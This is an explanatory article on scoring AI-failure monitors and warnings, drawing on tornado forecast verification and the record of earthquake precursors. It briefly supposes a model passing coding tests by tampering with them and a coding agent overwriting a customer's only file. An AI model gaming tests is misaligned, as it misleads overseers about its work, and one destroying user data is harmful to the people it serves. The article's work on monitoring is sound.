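# How to score early warnings of AI failure: lead time, false alarms and the record of earthquake precursors

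## What a warning claims and how it is counted

An early warning of AI failure is a claim that an AI system is going to go wrong. Some warnings come from a monitor, which is a rule or model that tracks an AI system and raises an alarm when the score it computes crosses a threshold. Others come from people who see a bad sign in test results or publish a forecast of serious harm. The failures range from a chatbot repeating one sentence until it reaches its length limit to a catastrophe that kills people.

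Researchers in two older fields make the same kind of claim. Seismologists have spent about a century studying precursors, signals that supposedly appear before an earthquake and indicate that it is coming. Meteorologists routinely warn of storms, and in the 1880s they began to argue in print about how to score such warnings. The arithmetic they developed works for an AI monitor with little change.

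### The five parts of a claim

A warning can turn out right or wrong only if it states which failure will occur, in which system, within what window, with what probability, and how far ahead. Seismologists arrived at nearly the same list. In the National Academies' *What Constitutes an Earthquake Prediction?*, a 1976 US panel asked predictors for a range of magnitudes, an area, a time interval narrow enough for others to judge the outcome, and a level of confidence. It also wanted scientists to record their failed predictions along with the successful ones.

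A prediction is easier to fulfil when any of its parts is vague. The Pacific Northwest Seismic Network's *Earthquake Prediction* gives the example of predicting a magnitude 4 earthquake somewhere in the United States in the next 30 days. The contiguous states have one about every three days, so this prediction will almost certainly come true and is uninformative. "A leading AI model will malfunction this year" has the same problem, since it doesn't specify a model or a minimum severity.

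The warning window is easily confused with lead time. The window is the period after an alarm within which the failure must begin for the alarm to count as a hit. Lead time is the time between the alarm and the onset, when the failure begins. Suppose a forecaster announces at 7:00 a.m. that a storm will strike before 3:00 p.m., and it arrives at 7:20 a.m. The window was eight hours and the lead time was twenty minutes.

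Many alarms either sound or stay silent, with no probability attached. To judge how much to believe one, people have to look up how often a failure followed earlier alarms. A published forecast can include a probability, such as 10%, but a single outcome will neither confirm nor refute it.

### Four kinds of AI failure warning

Some monitors raise alarms while a language model is generating text, which it does in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, built monitors for repetition loops, in which the model repeats the same passage until it reaches its token limit. The system here is a single response, and the whole episode takes seconds or minutes.

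Other monitors follow an agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps with software tools. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, describe an agent that was trying to restore picture messaging on a customer's phone. It repeated its repairs without changing the phone's network mode and passed the case on unsolved at step 20, seven steps after the monitor's first alarm at step 13. Users can choose the monitor's window, for example failure within the next three steps, but the paper notes that this does not guarantee a particular lead time.

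Warnings can also come from a training run, the long computation that produces a model. An engineer might notice halfway through that the model has started to pass coding tests by tampering with them, and warn that the finished version will cheat its users. The last kind of warning is a public or company forecast of serious harm, such as a company's announcement that its next model has a one-in-ten chance of enabling a major cyberattack within a year of release.

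These kinds of warning differ most in how many outcomes there are to score. De Negri and colleagues could sample ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from each of three models, which makes more than 100,000 cases. A company completes few large training runs, and forecasts of catastrophe may have no outcomes to count.

### The two-by-two table

Where outcomes exist, every case falls into one of four categories. An alarm followed by a failure is a hit, and an alarm with no failure is a false alarm. A failure without an alarm is a miss, and a case with neither is a correct silence.

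The standard worked example comes from Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps. In the spring of 1884 he forecast tornadoes for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. Twice a day he studied the new weather map and declared conditions in each district favourable or unfavourable to tornadoes, usually for the next eight hours. A forecast of "favourable" came true if at least one funnel cloud passed clearly inside the district in that time. He gave no probabilities. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled his results for March, April and May:

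| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of a tornado | 28 hits | 72 false alarms | 100 |
| Forecast of no tornado | 23 misses | 2,680 correct silences | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Four quantities follow from the table by division:

- **Base rate**, how often the event happens at all: (hits + misses) / all cases = 51 / 2,803 = 1.8%.
- **Detection rate**, the share of events that had an alarm: hits / (hits + misses) = 28 / 51 = 54.9%.
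- **False-alarm rate**, the share of quiet cases that had an alarm: false alarms / (false alarms + correct silences) = 72 / 2,752 = 2.6%.
- **False-alarm ratio**, the share of alarms that no event followed: false alarms / (hits + false alarms) = 72 / 100 = 72%.

Finley's false-alarm rate looks excellent and his false-alarm ratio looks poor, although both count the same 72 mistakes. The rate is low because he forecast no tornado on 97% of the quiet occasions. But quiet occasions outnumbered tornadoes by 54 to 1, so his false alarms still outnumbered his hits. Someone who has heard the alarm and is deciding whether to go down to the cellar needs the ratio, which is the share of alarms that are false.

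The number of correct silences is the most arbitrary in the table because it depends on how the scorer defines a case. If Finley had also covered enough quiet districts to have ten times as many correct silences, his false-alarm rate would have dropped below 0.3% with no improvement in his forecasting, while his false-alarm ratio would have stayed at 72%. The unit to count is fairly obvious for a monitor of AI responses, but not for public forecasts of harm, because nobody can count how many times last year a forecaster correctly refrained from predicting a disaster.

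The recorded outcomes can be wrong too. Finley had more than 800 reporting stations and admitted that they could not cover the territory, so some of his false alarms may have been tornadoes that nobody reported. Similarly, De Negri and colleagues count a response as healthy if it loops for a while and then stops by itself, so an alarm on such a response counts as false.

### Why 96.6% was a poor score

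Finley scored himself by the percentage of all his forecasts, "tornado" or "no tornado", that were correct. Over the three months this was (28 + 2,680) / 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months after his paper appeared, the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that it contained a "serious fallacy". Someone who forecast "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions, without looking at a map, would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%, and made 51 errors to Finley's 95.

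If a forecaster stopped issuing warnings, his hits would become misses, his false alarms would become correct forecasts, and nothing else would change. Issuing warnings is therefore more accurate than permanent silence only if hits outnumber false alarms. Finley's eight-hour forecasts for May met this condition, with 8 hits and 2 false alarms, and were 98.6% accurate, compared with 97.5% for silence. In March he had 6 hits and 37 false alarms, so silence would have been more accurate.

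Modern tornado warnings also fail this test. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) report that only about one in four US tornado warnings in 2003 came true. If accuracy were all that mattered, the National Weather Service should have stopped issuing them, which suggests that accuracy is a poor measure of warnings.

Gilbert proposed two replacements. For the simpler one he threw out the correct silences:

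hits / (hits + misses + false alarms) = 28 / 123 = 0.228

He saw himself that this number tends to be higher for common events than for rare ones. Scored the same way on his forecasts of *no* tornado, Finley gets 0.966. Gilbert therefore also subtracted the hits that luck alone would have brought. Tornadoes occurred in 51 of 2,803 cases, so 100 alarms scattered at random would have hit 100 × 51 / 2,803 = 1.82 of them on average. Taking these out above and below the line gives

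(28 − 1.82) / (123 − 1.82) = 0.216

and this time the answer is the same for tornadoes and for their absence. Both measures are still in use. Meteorologists call the simpler one the threat score or critical success index, names that date from 1949 and 1975, when others reinvented it, and the chance-corrected one the Gilbert skill score.

Later that year the logician C. S. Peirce suggested subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate, which gives Finley 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523. This is more than twice Gilbert's score for the same forecasts. When events are rare, the false-alarm rate stays close to zero almost whatever the forecaster does, so Peirce's score is close to the detection rate. If Finley had raised 72 more false alarms and changed nothing else, Peirce's score would have fallen only from 0.523 to 0.497, while Gilbert's corrected score would have fallen from 0.216 to 0.130.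 Gilbert's score is therefore more informative for a monitor whose users tire of false alarms.

Finley had some skill on any of these measures, since his 28 hits were about fifteen times what he would have got by chance. His score also depends on what counts as a hit. When a meteorologist named Curtis scored Finley's forecasts for June 1885 district by district, they got 0.21 on Gilbert's simpler measure. When Curtis also took neighbouring districts into account, the same forecasts got 0.40.

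AI monitors have Finley's problem whenever failures are uncommon. Apertus, one of the three language models that De Negri and colleagues tested, looped in 116 of roughly 3,650 test responses, a base rate of 3.2%. One of their monitors raised an alarm on nearly all of the 116, though sometimes only after the loop had begun. It also raised an alarm on 5.6% of the healthy responses, or about 200 false alarms. Its accuracy was 94.5%, lower than the 96.8% of a monitor that never raised an alarm and so made 116 errors.

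### One abbreviation for two quantities

Meteorologists and machine-learning researchers use FAR for different fractions. In the scoring guide of the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body under the World Meteorological Organization, it means the false-alarm ratio, which is the share of warnings that were false. In machine learning it usually means the false-alarm rate, which is the share of non-events that drew a warning. The guide's invented year of rain forecasts has 82 hits, 38 false alarms, 23 misses and 222 correct forecasts of no rain, so the ratio is 38 / 120 = 0.32 and the rate is 38 / 260 = 0.15. The two are of similar size because rain is common in this example, but they differ by a factor of 27 for Finley's forecasts of tornadoes, which are much rarer.

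Huang and colleagues use FAR for the false-alarm rate, the share of an agent's successful runs on which the monitor raises an alarm, and they aim for 10%. The figure for US tornado warnings in 2003, also labelled FAR, was 0.76. A reader who put these side by side would think the agent monitor far superior. The base rate is what connects them. With base rate *b*, detection rate *D* and false-alarm rate *F*,

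false-alarm ratio = *F*(1 − *b*) / [*F*(1 − *b*) + *D* *b*]

If 5% of an agent's runs fail, and the monitor flags 80% of those and 10% of the successful runs, its false-alarm rate is 10%. Its false-alarm ratio, the share of alarms that are false, is 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.04), or about 70%, which is not far from the ratio for the tornado warnings.

Meteorologists sometimes confuse the terms "false alarm rate" and "false alarm ratio". Barnes and colleagues called the tornado figure a false alarm "rate" in 2007 and corrected themselves in *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009). They also surveyed the American Meteorological Society's journals for 2001 to 2007 and found that 10 of the 26 articles using either term did so inconsistently with the accepted definitions.

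CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, contains a related slip. It gives odds of roughly 45 to 1 that one of Finley's tornado forecasts would be a hit rather than a false alarm, but the actual odds were 28 to 72. The 45 is an odds ratio, which Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, obtains by dividing the odds of an alarm when a tornado came (28 to 23) by the odds of an alarm when none did (72 to 2,680). The odds ratio is a legitimate measure of skill, but it does not measure how likely an alarm is to be correct.

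### Thresholds and AUROC

Finley's forecasts were yes or no, but most AI monitors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which the alarm sounds. A lower threshold detects more failures but also raises more false alarms. De Negri and colleagues start from a false-alarm budget, the highest false-alarm rate the operator will accept. They find the lowest threshold that triggers alarms on no more than, say, 5% of the healthy responses in one set of data, then use the same threshold to test on another. Huang and colleagues set their threshold in much the same way, using successful runs and a budget of 10%. Their monitor then detected an average of 56% to 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark.

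Each threshold yields its own two-by-two table. Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold traces a curve called the receiver operating characteristic, and AUROC is the area under it. AUROC is also the chance that the monitor scores a random failing case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three failing responses score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four healthy ones score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. There are twelve ways to pair a failing response with a healthy one, and the failing response has the higher score in ten of them, so AUROC is 10 / 12 = 0.83.

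AUROC lets researchers compare monitors before choosing a threshold, and it does not depend on the base rate. In operation, however, the share of alarms that are false depends on both. The Apertus monitor with about 200 false alarms has an AUROC of 0.9994, yet about 63% of its alarms are false at its chosen threshold. A stricter threshold would lower that share, but alarms would come later or not at all.

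An AUROC of 0.5 is not always the right baseline, either. De Negri and colleagues calculated that alarms that flag tokens at random have an AUROC of 0.89 on Apertus. This is probably because looping responses always run to the limit of 4,096 tokens while most healthy ones stop well before it, so random alarms have more chances to flag a looping response. AUROC also doesn't measure whether the alarm came before or after the onset, which is most of what matters for a warning.

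### Why earthquakes and weather

Many people have claimed to predict earthquakes, but hardly any of their claims have been confirmed. The US Geological Survey says that no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake, while the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network counts one well-known success, at Haicheng, China, in 1975. Large earthquakes are rare, unusual readings before them are common, and people often identify the precursor after the earthquake. People who look for signs of trouble in an AI training run or forecast an AI catastrophe face similar conditions.

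Weather forecasters learn within hours or days whether they were right, and they can forecast again the next day. Finley collected 2,803 outcomes in three months, enough for Gilbert to show what was wrong with Finley's score that same year. Monitors of AI responses and agent runs produce outcomes at least as fast, so their builders can use the meteorologists' methods almost unchanged.

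## What happened to claimed earthquake precursors

In the early 1970s, many seismologists expected to be predicting earthquakes soon. Researchers in California and the Soviet Union had reported that the ratio between the speeds of two types of seismic wave changed by about 10% before earthquakes. They attributed the change to fluid seeping into tiny cracks that open in rock under stress. *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports that other groups repeated the measurements and found changes of no more than 1 or 2%, which they could not reliably reproduce.

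The US Congress funded prediction research anyway. *Earthquake prediction: Gone and back again* (Johnson, 2012) describes the $30 million earthquake programme that Congress set up in 1977, with up to half the money intended for prediction. John Filson, who ran the earthquake office of the US Geological Survey (USGS) at the time, remembers colleagues phoning him at dinner to report a big signal and insist that he do something. When no earthquake had followed after two or three days, he would call back and learn that a capacitor had burnt out.

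### Haicheng and Tangshan

Some of the optimism came from the Haicheng earthquake, the one large earthquake that people commonly say was predicted. In 1974 China's National Earthquake Bureau concluded that a major earthquake would strike the province around Haicheng within two years. It trained more than 100,000 volunteers to watch for cloudy wells and restless animals. A swarm of small earthquakes began in early February 1975, and officials moved people out of their homes. At 7:36 p.m. on 4 February a magnitude 7.3 earthquake destroyed or badly damaged about half the buildings in the region.

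Accounts of the lead time differ. According to Johnson, the evacuation was fully under way by 2 p.m. that day, five and a half hours before the earthquake. Nautilus' *The Last of the Earthquake Predictors* (2016) dates the order to the previous morning, which would make the lead time about a day and a half.

The number of deaths is also disputed. Early reports said "very few" people were killed, but an official Chinese publication of 1988, cited in *Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted* (Geller, Jackson and colleagues, 1997), gives 1,328 deaths and 16,980 injuries. Other accounts put the deaths at just over 2,000. The evacuation probably still saved many lives, and Cicerone, Ebel and Britton (2009) take this view in *A systematic compilation of earthquake precursors*. The USGS has estimated that deaths and injuries could have reached 150,000 without the evacuation.

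It is less clear that anyone had a method for predicting the earthquake. The swarm started more than 24 hours before the main earthquake and residents could feel many of the shocks, so Geller and colleagues suspect that some people left of their own accord. They also warn that political pressure may have influenced the reports, because belief in earthquake prediction was a sign of loyalty to the party during the Cultural Revolution. Cao Xianqing, the seismologist behind the warning, later admitted that he had relied partly on the small earthquakes and mostly on an old book's claim that heavy autumn rain would "surely be followed" by a winter earthquake. Some residents refused to leave because earlier alarms had been false. Nobody can work out the false-alarm ratio without a count of those alarms.

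On 28 July 1976, less than 18 months after the Haicheng earthquake, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck Tangshan and killed at least 240,000 people. Chinese seismologists had not predicted it. Jordan and colleagues know of no similar scheme that has had a comparable success since Haicheng.

### Parkfield

At Parkfield, a village on California's San Andreas fault, the USGS wrote down its forecast and set up instruments before the earthquake happened, whereas people pieced together the story of Haicheng afterwards. Six similar earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck Parkfield between 1857 and 1966, on average 22 years apart. In 1985 the USGS forecast with 95% confidence that the next would come before 1993. Researchers installed seismometers, magnetometers and strainmeters, which measure how the ground stretches, across the area.

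The earthquake came on 28 September 2004, more than eleven years after the deadline. The forecast was based on only five intervals between earthquakes. The forecasters took the standard deviation of those intervals to be about a fifth of the mean, or 4.4 years, so the actual gap of 38 years was more than three standard deviations too long, which is hard to attribute to chance. In two similar experiments, in the Tokai region of Japan and the Mudurnu Valley in Turkey, the expected earthquakes also did not occur within the forecast window.

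The Parkfield earthquake came late, but it was a good test of precursors because the instruments were already running. The strainmeters registered no significant change beforehand. An array that had monitored electric currents in the ground since 1988 picked up nothing before this earthquake or any other nearby earthquake above magnitude 4 since 1989. The large foreshock that scientists expected did not occur either. The seismologist David Schaff later did a day-by-day search for changes in wave speed, using background vibrations recorded by 13 seismometers within 20 km of the epicentre. He found none in the days before the earthquake, though he allowed that a change could have been too small, too brief or in the wrong place to detect.

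In one partial exception, researchers sent artificial waves through the ground near Parkfield and found that the waves slowed slightly a few hours before two small earthquakes. Jordan and colleagues consider these data too limited to show that the slowing was connected to the earthquakes.

### Electrical and magnetic signals

In Greece, P. Varotsos, K. Alexopoulos and K. Nomikos have claimed for decades that distinctive electrical signals travel through the ground before earthquakes. Their method, called VAN after their initials, uses a calibrated set of stations to work out which region will rupture. They offer it for short-term prediction, which Jordan and colleagues take to mean up to a few months ahead.

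Geller and colleagues found no merit in VAN's claims. Some of the signals came from industrial equipment, and they saw no compelling evidence connecting the rest to earthquakes. They blamed the length of the controversy on VAN's failure to state its claims in a form that others could test. Jordan and colleagues note that some published observations support VAN but that later tests did not confirm its claimed success.

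The magnetic signal before the Loma Prieta earthquake in California looked like stronger evidence, partly because it was recorded by chance. A magnetometer at Corralitos was monitoring background magnetic noise for reasons unrelated to earthquakes when the magnitude 7.1 earthquake began 7 km away on 17 October 1989. The noise had risen slightly about a month earlier and more noticeably about two weeks earlier. It rose steeply in the last three hours and kept growing until the earthquake cut the power. The claimed lead time therefore ranges from three hours to a month, depending on which rise counts as the alarm.

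In 2009 a review by Cicerone and colleagues, which was sympathetic to precursors, still called this observation "uncontested". The same year, Jeremy Thomas, Jeffrey Love and Malcolm Johnston re-examined the record and attributed the signal to a malfunction in the sensor system. Only one magnetometer had been nearby, so they had no second record to check it against. When an earthquake struck L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, a station 6 km from the epicentre detected no such signal.

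Researchers in the USGS geomagnetism programme have checked several other reports of this kind, including one from Guam in 1993, and have so far concluded that each signal was either bad data or normal variation in the Earth's magnetic field. *Reported geomagnetic and ionospheric precursors to earthquakes* (2012) lists problems that recur in such reports. Many lack measurements from long before and long after the earthquake, so readers cannot tell how unusual the signal was. The signals also do not reappear at a much larger size during the earthquake itself, even though that is when the fault releases most of its energy.

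### Two reviews of the evidence

In the late 1980s a panel of the International Association of Seismology and Physics of the Earth's Interior (IASPEI) invited researchers to nominate precursors for peer review. It asked them to define the anomaly precisely, measure how far it stood out from the noise, show that at least two stations had recorded it, and report the results that counted against the precursor as well as those that supported it. By 1994 it had evaluated 40 nominations. It rejected 31, left four undecided and placed five on a preliminary list of significant precursors. Three of the five were patterns of small earthquakes. The other two were changes in groundwater, each observed only once.

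Even the listed precursors fell short of the panel's own standard. According to Geller and colleagues, one of the first three listed had no clear definition of an anomaly, another had no count of false alarms or missed earthquakes, and the third was recorded at one station before one earthquake. In 1997 the panel's chair wrote that it was unclear whether anyone understood the five listed precursors well enough to use them for prediction.

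The second review followed the L'Aquila earthquake of 6 April 2009, which killed more than 300 people. In the weeks before it, a local laboratory technician, G. Giuliani, had issued predictions that he reportedly based on radon, a radioactive gas that escapes from rock. At least two were false alarms. The Italian government then appointed an international commission of ten geoscientists, Jordan and colleagues, who found no evidence that Giuliani had given the authorities a valid prediction of the main earthquake.

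The commission set out to find a *diagnostic* precursor, meaning a change from which one can predict the location, time and magnitude of a coming earthquake with high probability and low error rates. Under this definition it is not enough for a signal to appear before earthquakes. It must also be mostly absent when no earthquake is coming. The commission went through the main candidates and found none that qualified. These are some of the candidates it considered:

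| Signal | Claim | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Radon | 125 reported changes before 86 earthquakes | Only about 10% of radon anomalies came before an earthquake |
| Ground strain | Slip speeds up on a fault before it breaks | Strainmeters near five earthquakes in Italy, California and Japan showed no significant change |
| Heat seen by satellite | The surface warms by 2–4°C before large earthquakes | Over seven years in California, normal variation was too large to reveal any link |
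| Animal behaviour | Animals sense a coming earthquake | No credible evidence that they sense anything instruments cannot |
| Patterns of small earthquakes | Computer programs can identify regions at higher risk for months or years | Probability gains of two to four over a simple forecast, with roughly 30–70% false alarms |

An alarm at every radon anomaly, for example, would have been false about 90% of the time. The reported anomalies also came anywhere from hours to months before the earthquake and up to 1,000 km away, and the earthquakes ranged from below magnitude 1.5 to 7.9. With limits that wide, a researcher who finds an anomaly will nearly always find an earthquake to match it.

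The programs that look for patterns of small earthquakes did best. Their developers tested them on earthquakes that happened after the rules were set, and the programs beat the simple forecast by more than chance would explain. But critics dispute the choice of that forecast, and a single alarm for Italy could cover an area larger than Switzerland.

Jordan and colleagues blamed much of the field's failure on its methods. Researchers had seldom measured the background noise for long enough to count false alarms, and they had often tested a method on the same earthquakes they had used to tune it. The failure may also have a physical cause. Two laser strainmeters about 20 km from the L'Aquila epicentre showed that any slip before the magnitude 6.3 earthquake had less than one two-millionth of the earthquake's seismic moment, the quantity from which seismologists calculate magnitude. That limit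 is equivalent to an earthquake of about magnitude 2. If large earthquakes start this small, their beginnings will usually be undetectable from the surface. Even a detectable beginning would not reveal how large the earthquake would become.

### The dispute over GPS and slow slip

In 2023 Quentin Bletery and Jean-Mathieu Nocquet, two researchers in France, claimed to have found slip on a much larger scale. They collected GPS records from the 48 hours before 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more. Slip before any one of these would be too faint to see, so they combined the records of 3,026 stations. For each station they calculated how the ground would move if the fault began to slip at the point where the earthquake later started. Then, for every five-minute step, they computed

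*S* = sum over all stations of (measured movement · expected movement) / noise²

The dot denotes a dot product, which is positive when the two movements point in roughly the same direction and negative when they point in roughly opposite directions. Random movements should largely cancel out, but real slip would make *S* grow.

*S* rose during roughly the last two hours before the earthquakes. The average slip would have to match an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 to cause such a rise. Bletery told Scientific American that this was "solid evidence that there is something happening before large earthquakes".

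Temblor's *Do earthquakes produce signals before they rupture?* reports that Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard disagreed. GPS stations in the same region share errors, some of which may come from satellite orbits and the atmosphere, so the stations can seem to move together while the ground is still. When Bradley and Hubbard subtracted this common-mode noise, the two-hour rise disappeared.

Bletery and Nocquet (2024), in *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?*, confirmed this. They repeated the subtraction for the 31 earthquakes that had enough distant stations, and the rise vanished. The shared noise alone produced a similar rise. They argue that the subtraction may also remove real slip, since slip would move distant stations a little too. When they added artificial slip to real GPS noise from a day earlier and subtracted the shared movement, the artificial slip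 disappeared. But with noise from other periods, the subtraction generally made the artificial slip easier to see. These tests show that the subtraction can hide real slip, but not that it did so here.

Bletery and Nocquet also estimated how often noise alone would produce such a rise. After smoothing *S*, they divided its final level by its highest earlier level and got 1.82. At randomly chosen times, the ratio was at least that high in only 0.3% of cases. In another test, they kept the real data but shuffled the expected movements among the stations that had recorded each earthquake, and 6.5% of the shuffles did as well as the correct arrangement. The second test bears more directly on Bradley and Hubbard's objection, because noise shared by a whole network would survive the shuffling. Bletery and Nocquet accept that a significant part of the signal may be noise, but in their abstract they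 put the chance that common-mode noise produced it at "well below 1 %", which is consistent only with the first kind of test.

The rise is much weaker when three well-recorded earthquakes are left out. Bletery and Nocquet have also withdrawn a related claim, that an oscillation in the GPS data before Japan's magnitude 9.0 earthquake in 2011 was a possible precursor. However, when they extended the data to 109 earthquakes, the ratio rose from 1.82 to 2.1. This is encouraging for their claim, but they pooled the old and new earthquakes, so it does not show whether the new ones alone would have produced the signal.

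*Assessing precursory signals with kinematic GNSS* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tried the method on a single earthquake, the magnitude 7.8 Kahramanmaraş earthquake in Türkiye in February 2023. At first, data from 24 stations seemed to show several hours of accelerating slip, equivalent to a magnitude 7.0 earthquake. Subtracting common-mode noise did not remove the signal, which was strongest at the earthquake's true starting point. Its ratio was 3.67, far higher than at any of 192 random times in the preceding five weeks.

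But the earthquake had struck at 1:17 a.m. UTC, and the team had processed the GPS data one UTC day at a time. The satellite orbit and clock data jump slightly at midnight, which left a step in the records of the most influential stations. When the team processed the 48 hours as one continuous record, the slip vanished. This cannot explain all of Bletery and Nocquet's result, since only some of their earthquakes struck near midnight UTC, but it shows that a data-processing error can pass several of the checks they rely on.

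Even if the slip is real, nobody can yet use it as a warning. According to *GPS satellites may be able to detect earthquakes before they happen*, Bletery says instruments would have to be some 50 times more sensitive to detect it before a single earthquake. Seismologist Roland Bürgmann, quoted by SciTechDaily, says it is unclear whether such slip is specific to large earthquakes. If faults often slip this way and then stop without a large earthquake, most alarms would be false.

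### Newer claims and machine learning

Researchers continue to find signals in old records. *Remotely sensing stress evolution in elastic media* (2025) describes changes in background seismic noise days before five earthquakes, and almost four months before a sixth, in Chile in 2010. It does not present these changes as a precursor that is ready for use. *Advance identification of where the 2026 Kumamoto earthquake would begin* (2026) reports that this magnitude 7.1 earthquake in Japan started in a zone that seismologists had already singled out, because larger shocks made up an unusually high share of the small earthquakes there. The same anomaly was present in data going back to 2019, so it did not indicate when the earthquake would come.

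At least one machine-learning program has been tested on forecasts made in advance. A University of Texas team trained it on five years of seismic recordings and entered it in a competition in China, where it issued weekly forecasts for 30 weeks. According to UT Austin's *AI-Driven Earthquake Forecasting Shows Promise in Trials*, the program came first among 600 entries, correctly predicting 14 earthquakes, missing one and giving eight false warnings. Its detection rate was 14 / 15, or 93%, and its false-alarm ratio was 8 / 22, or 36%.

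These figures are far better than Finley's for tornadoes, but they are hard to interpret. A prediction counted as correct if the earthquake fell within about 200 miles of the predicted spot, and a circle of that radius is larger than Italy. The university gives no result for a simple rule, such as warning every week of an earthquake in the most active area, and with 600 entries, luck probably helped the winner. The university's headline claim that the program predicted 70% of earthquakes does not match the counts. The 70% may instead be the percentage of forecasts that were correct, the measure that made Finley's forecasts look better than they were. If the program correctly gave no warning in the remaining seven weeks, that percentage is (14 + 7) / 30, or exactly 70%.

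### Foreshocks

A small earthquake makes a large one more likely. Earthquakes cluster because each one changes the stress on the rock around it and can set off others, occasionally a larger one. Seismologists then call the first earthquake a foreshock, but they can do so only afterwards because nobody has found a feature that distinguishes a foreshock from any other small earthquake at the time.

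Even a large increase in probability can leave an earthquake unlikely. In an example from Jordan and colleagues, the long-term record gives a 0.01% chance of a damaging earthquake in a certain small area and period. Recent small earthquakes might raise this a hundredfold, to 1%. If officials evacuated whenever the chance reached 1%, no damaging earthquake would follow about 99 of every 100 evacuations. The models in use produce increases of 100 to 1,000 times, figures the commission calls highly uncertain, and the probability of a large earthquake still typically stays below 1% a day. An AI monitor has the same problem if the failure it is meant to detect is rare enough.

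Most large earthquakes also happen without a clear foreshock, so warnings based on such foreshocks would miss them. Worldwide, only about 15% of large earthquakes have a foreshock within one unit of their magnitude, within 75 km and in the previous ten days.

Small earthquakes had been shaking L'Aquila since January 2009, and a magnitude 4.1 shock struck on 30 March. Italy's commission on major risks met the next day and concluded, correctly, that a series of small earthquakes was not a "sure precursor" of a strong one. A strong earthquake struck six days after the meeting.

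### Whether prediction is possible at all

Geller and colleagues think that individual large earthquakes are probably unpredictable in principle. They argue that the Earth's crust is in a state of self-organised criticality, in which any small earthquake has some chance of cascading into a large one. Whether it does depends on fine details of the rock throughout a large volume, well beyond the fault. To predict a large earthquake, seismologists would need to know these details very accurately and have a theory for turning them into a forecast, and they have neither. On this view, a large earthquake starts as a small one that keeps growing, so there is no special state beforehand for instruments to detect.

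The main evidence offered for the view that the Earth's crust is in a critical state is the distribution of earthquake sizes. Earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude, and this pattern is smooth for all but the largest. Systems in a critical state typically show this pattern, but it does not prove that the crust is in one. Jordan and colleagues point out that a fault system of limited size cannot remain in a critical state permanently. Its largest earthquakes rupture the whole system and relieve the stress, after which it should be quieter for a time. At least the largest earthquakes may therefore be somewhat predictable.

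The argument also assumes that large and small earthquakes begin alike. Strainmeter records from L'Aquila support this, since they show that any slip before the earthquake was at most equivalent to a magnitude 2 earthquake. In laboratory experiments, slip speeds up before a rupture, but typically for only about a microsecond. Bletery and Nocquet argue that this acceleration could last much longer on an uneven natural fault. If they are right that slip equivalent to magnitude 6.3 comes before earthquakes of magnitude 7 and above, those earthquakes begin differently from small ones, and Geller and colleagues are wrong on this point.

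Geller and colleagues add that in practice it makes little difference whether prediction is impossible or just extremely hard. Each failed attempt should lower our expectations of the next, and after a century of failures they think it unwise to spend heavily on monitoring possible precursors. This is a stronger argument against repeating old searches with similar equipment than against trying instruments that could detect much fainter signals, which the remaining optimists are counting on. One of them, the former satellite engineer Tom Bleier, had a network of 165 magnetometer stations by 2016. It had recorded seven earthquakes above magnitude 5, with distinctive pulses in the weeks before several of them, but lightning, solar storms and passing cars also disturb the readings. Bleier said he was not ready to publish predictions.

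## Measuring lead time

Lead time is the time from the alarm to the onset of the failure, but many published figures use a later event as the endpoint, which makes the alarm look earlier than it was. This happens easily with AI because many failures have no obvious start. An agent's log records when a run ended, but somebody has to read it to decide where the run went wrong.

### Where the clock stops

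Imagine that a coding agent starts work at 10:00 and overwrites the only copy of a customer's file at 10:10. A monitor raises an alarm at 10:12. The first error message appears at 10:15, an engineer notices the problem at 10:25, and the run ends at 10:40. The lead time of the alarm depends on the end point:

| The clock stops at | Time | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Onset (the agent overwrites the file) | 10:10 | −2 minutes |
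| First visible sign (the error message) | 10:15 | 3 minutes |
| Human recognition (the engineer notices) | 10:25 | 13 minutes |
| End of the run | 10:40 | 28 minutes |

Only the figure of −2 minutes shows how much notice anyone had before the failure, and therefore whether the alarm could have saved the file. The other figures show that the engineer could have known 13 minutes sooner than she did, and that stopping the run at the alarm would have saved 28 minutes of computing.

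Even when lead time is measured to the onset of an event, it can be overstated because the first report may come after the event began. *Warning Verification Pitfalls Explained*, a blog series from the US National Severe Storms Laboratory, describes this problem for warnings that forecasters check against scattered reports. Suppose a hail warning goes out at 3:00, hail starts at 3:05, and the only report is of hail at 3:25. The recorded lead time is 25 minutes, although the true lead time is five. An AI company that learns of failures from user complaints would overstate its lead times in the same way.

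Lead time also depends on when the clock starts. Weather services start the clock when they issue a warning, although people may hear of it minutes later. If a monitor checks its data every half hour, its alarm may come half an hour after the reading that triggered it.

### Earthquake early warning

Earthquake early warning systems, which operate in Japan, Mexico and on the US West Coast, show why the end point matters. They detect an earthquake that has already begun and alert places that the strong shaking has not yet reached, so they give lead time before the shaking but do not predict the earthquake.

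Earthquake early warning systems work because the most damaging waves are not the first to arrive, and an electronic alert travels far faster than any of them. P waves travel at roughly 6 km per second and usually do little damage. S waves, which shake the ground harder, travel at roughly 3.5 km per second. Suppose the nearest seismometer is 12 km from where the rupture starts. The P waves reach it after 2 seconds, and the system needs perhaps another 5 seconds to analyse them and send an alert. The S waves reach a city 100 km away after about 29 seconds, so people there have about 22 seconds to get under a table. A town within about 25 km gets no warning, because the S waves arrive before the alert does.

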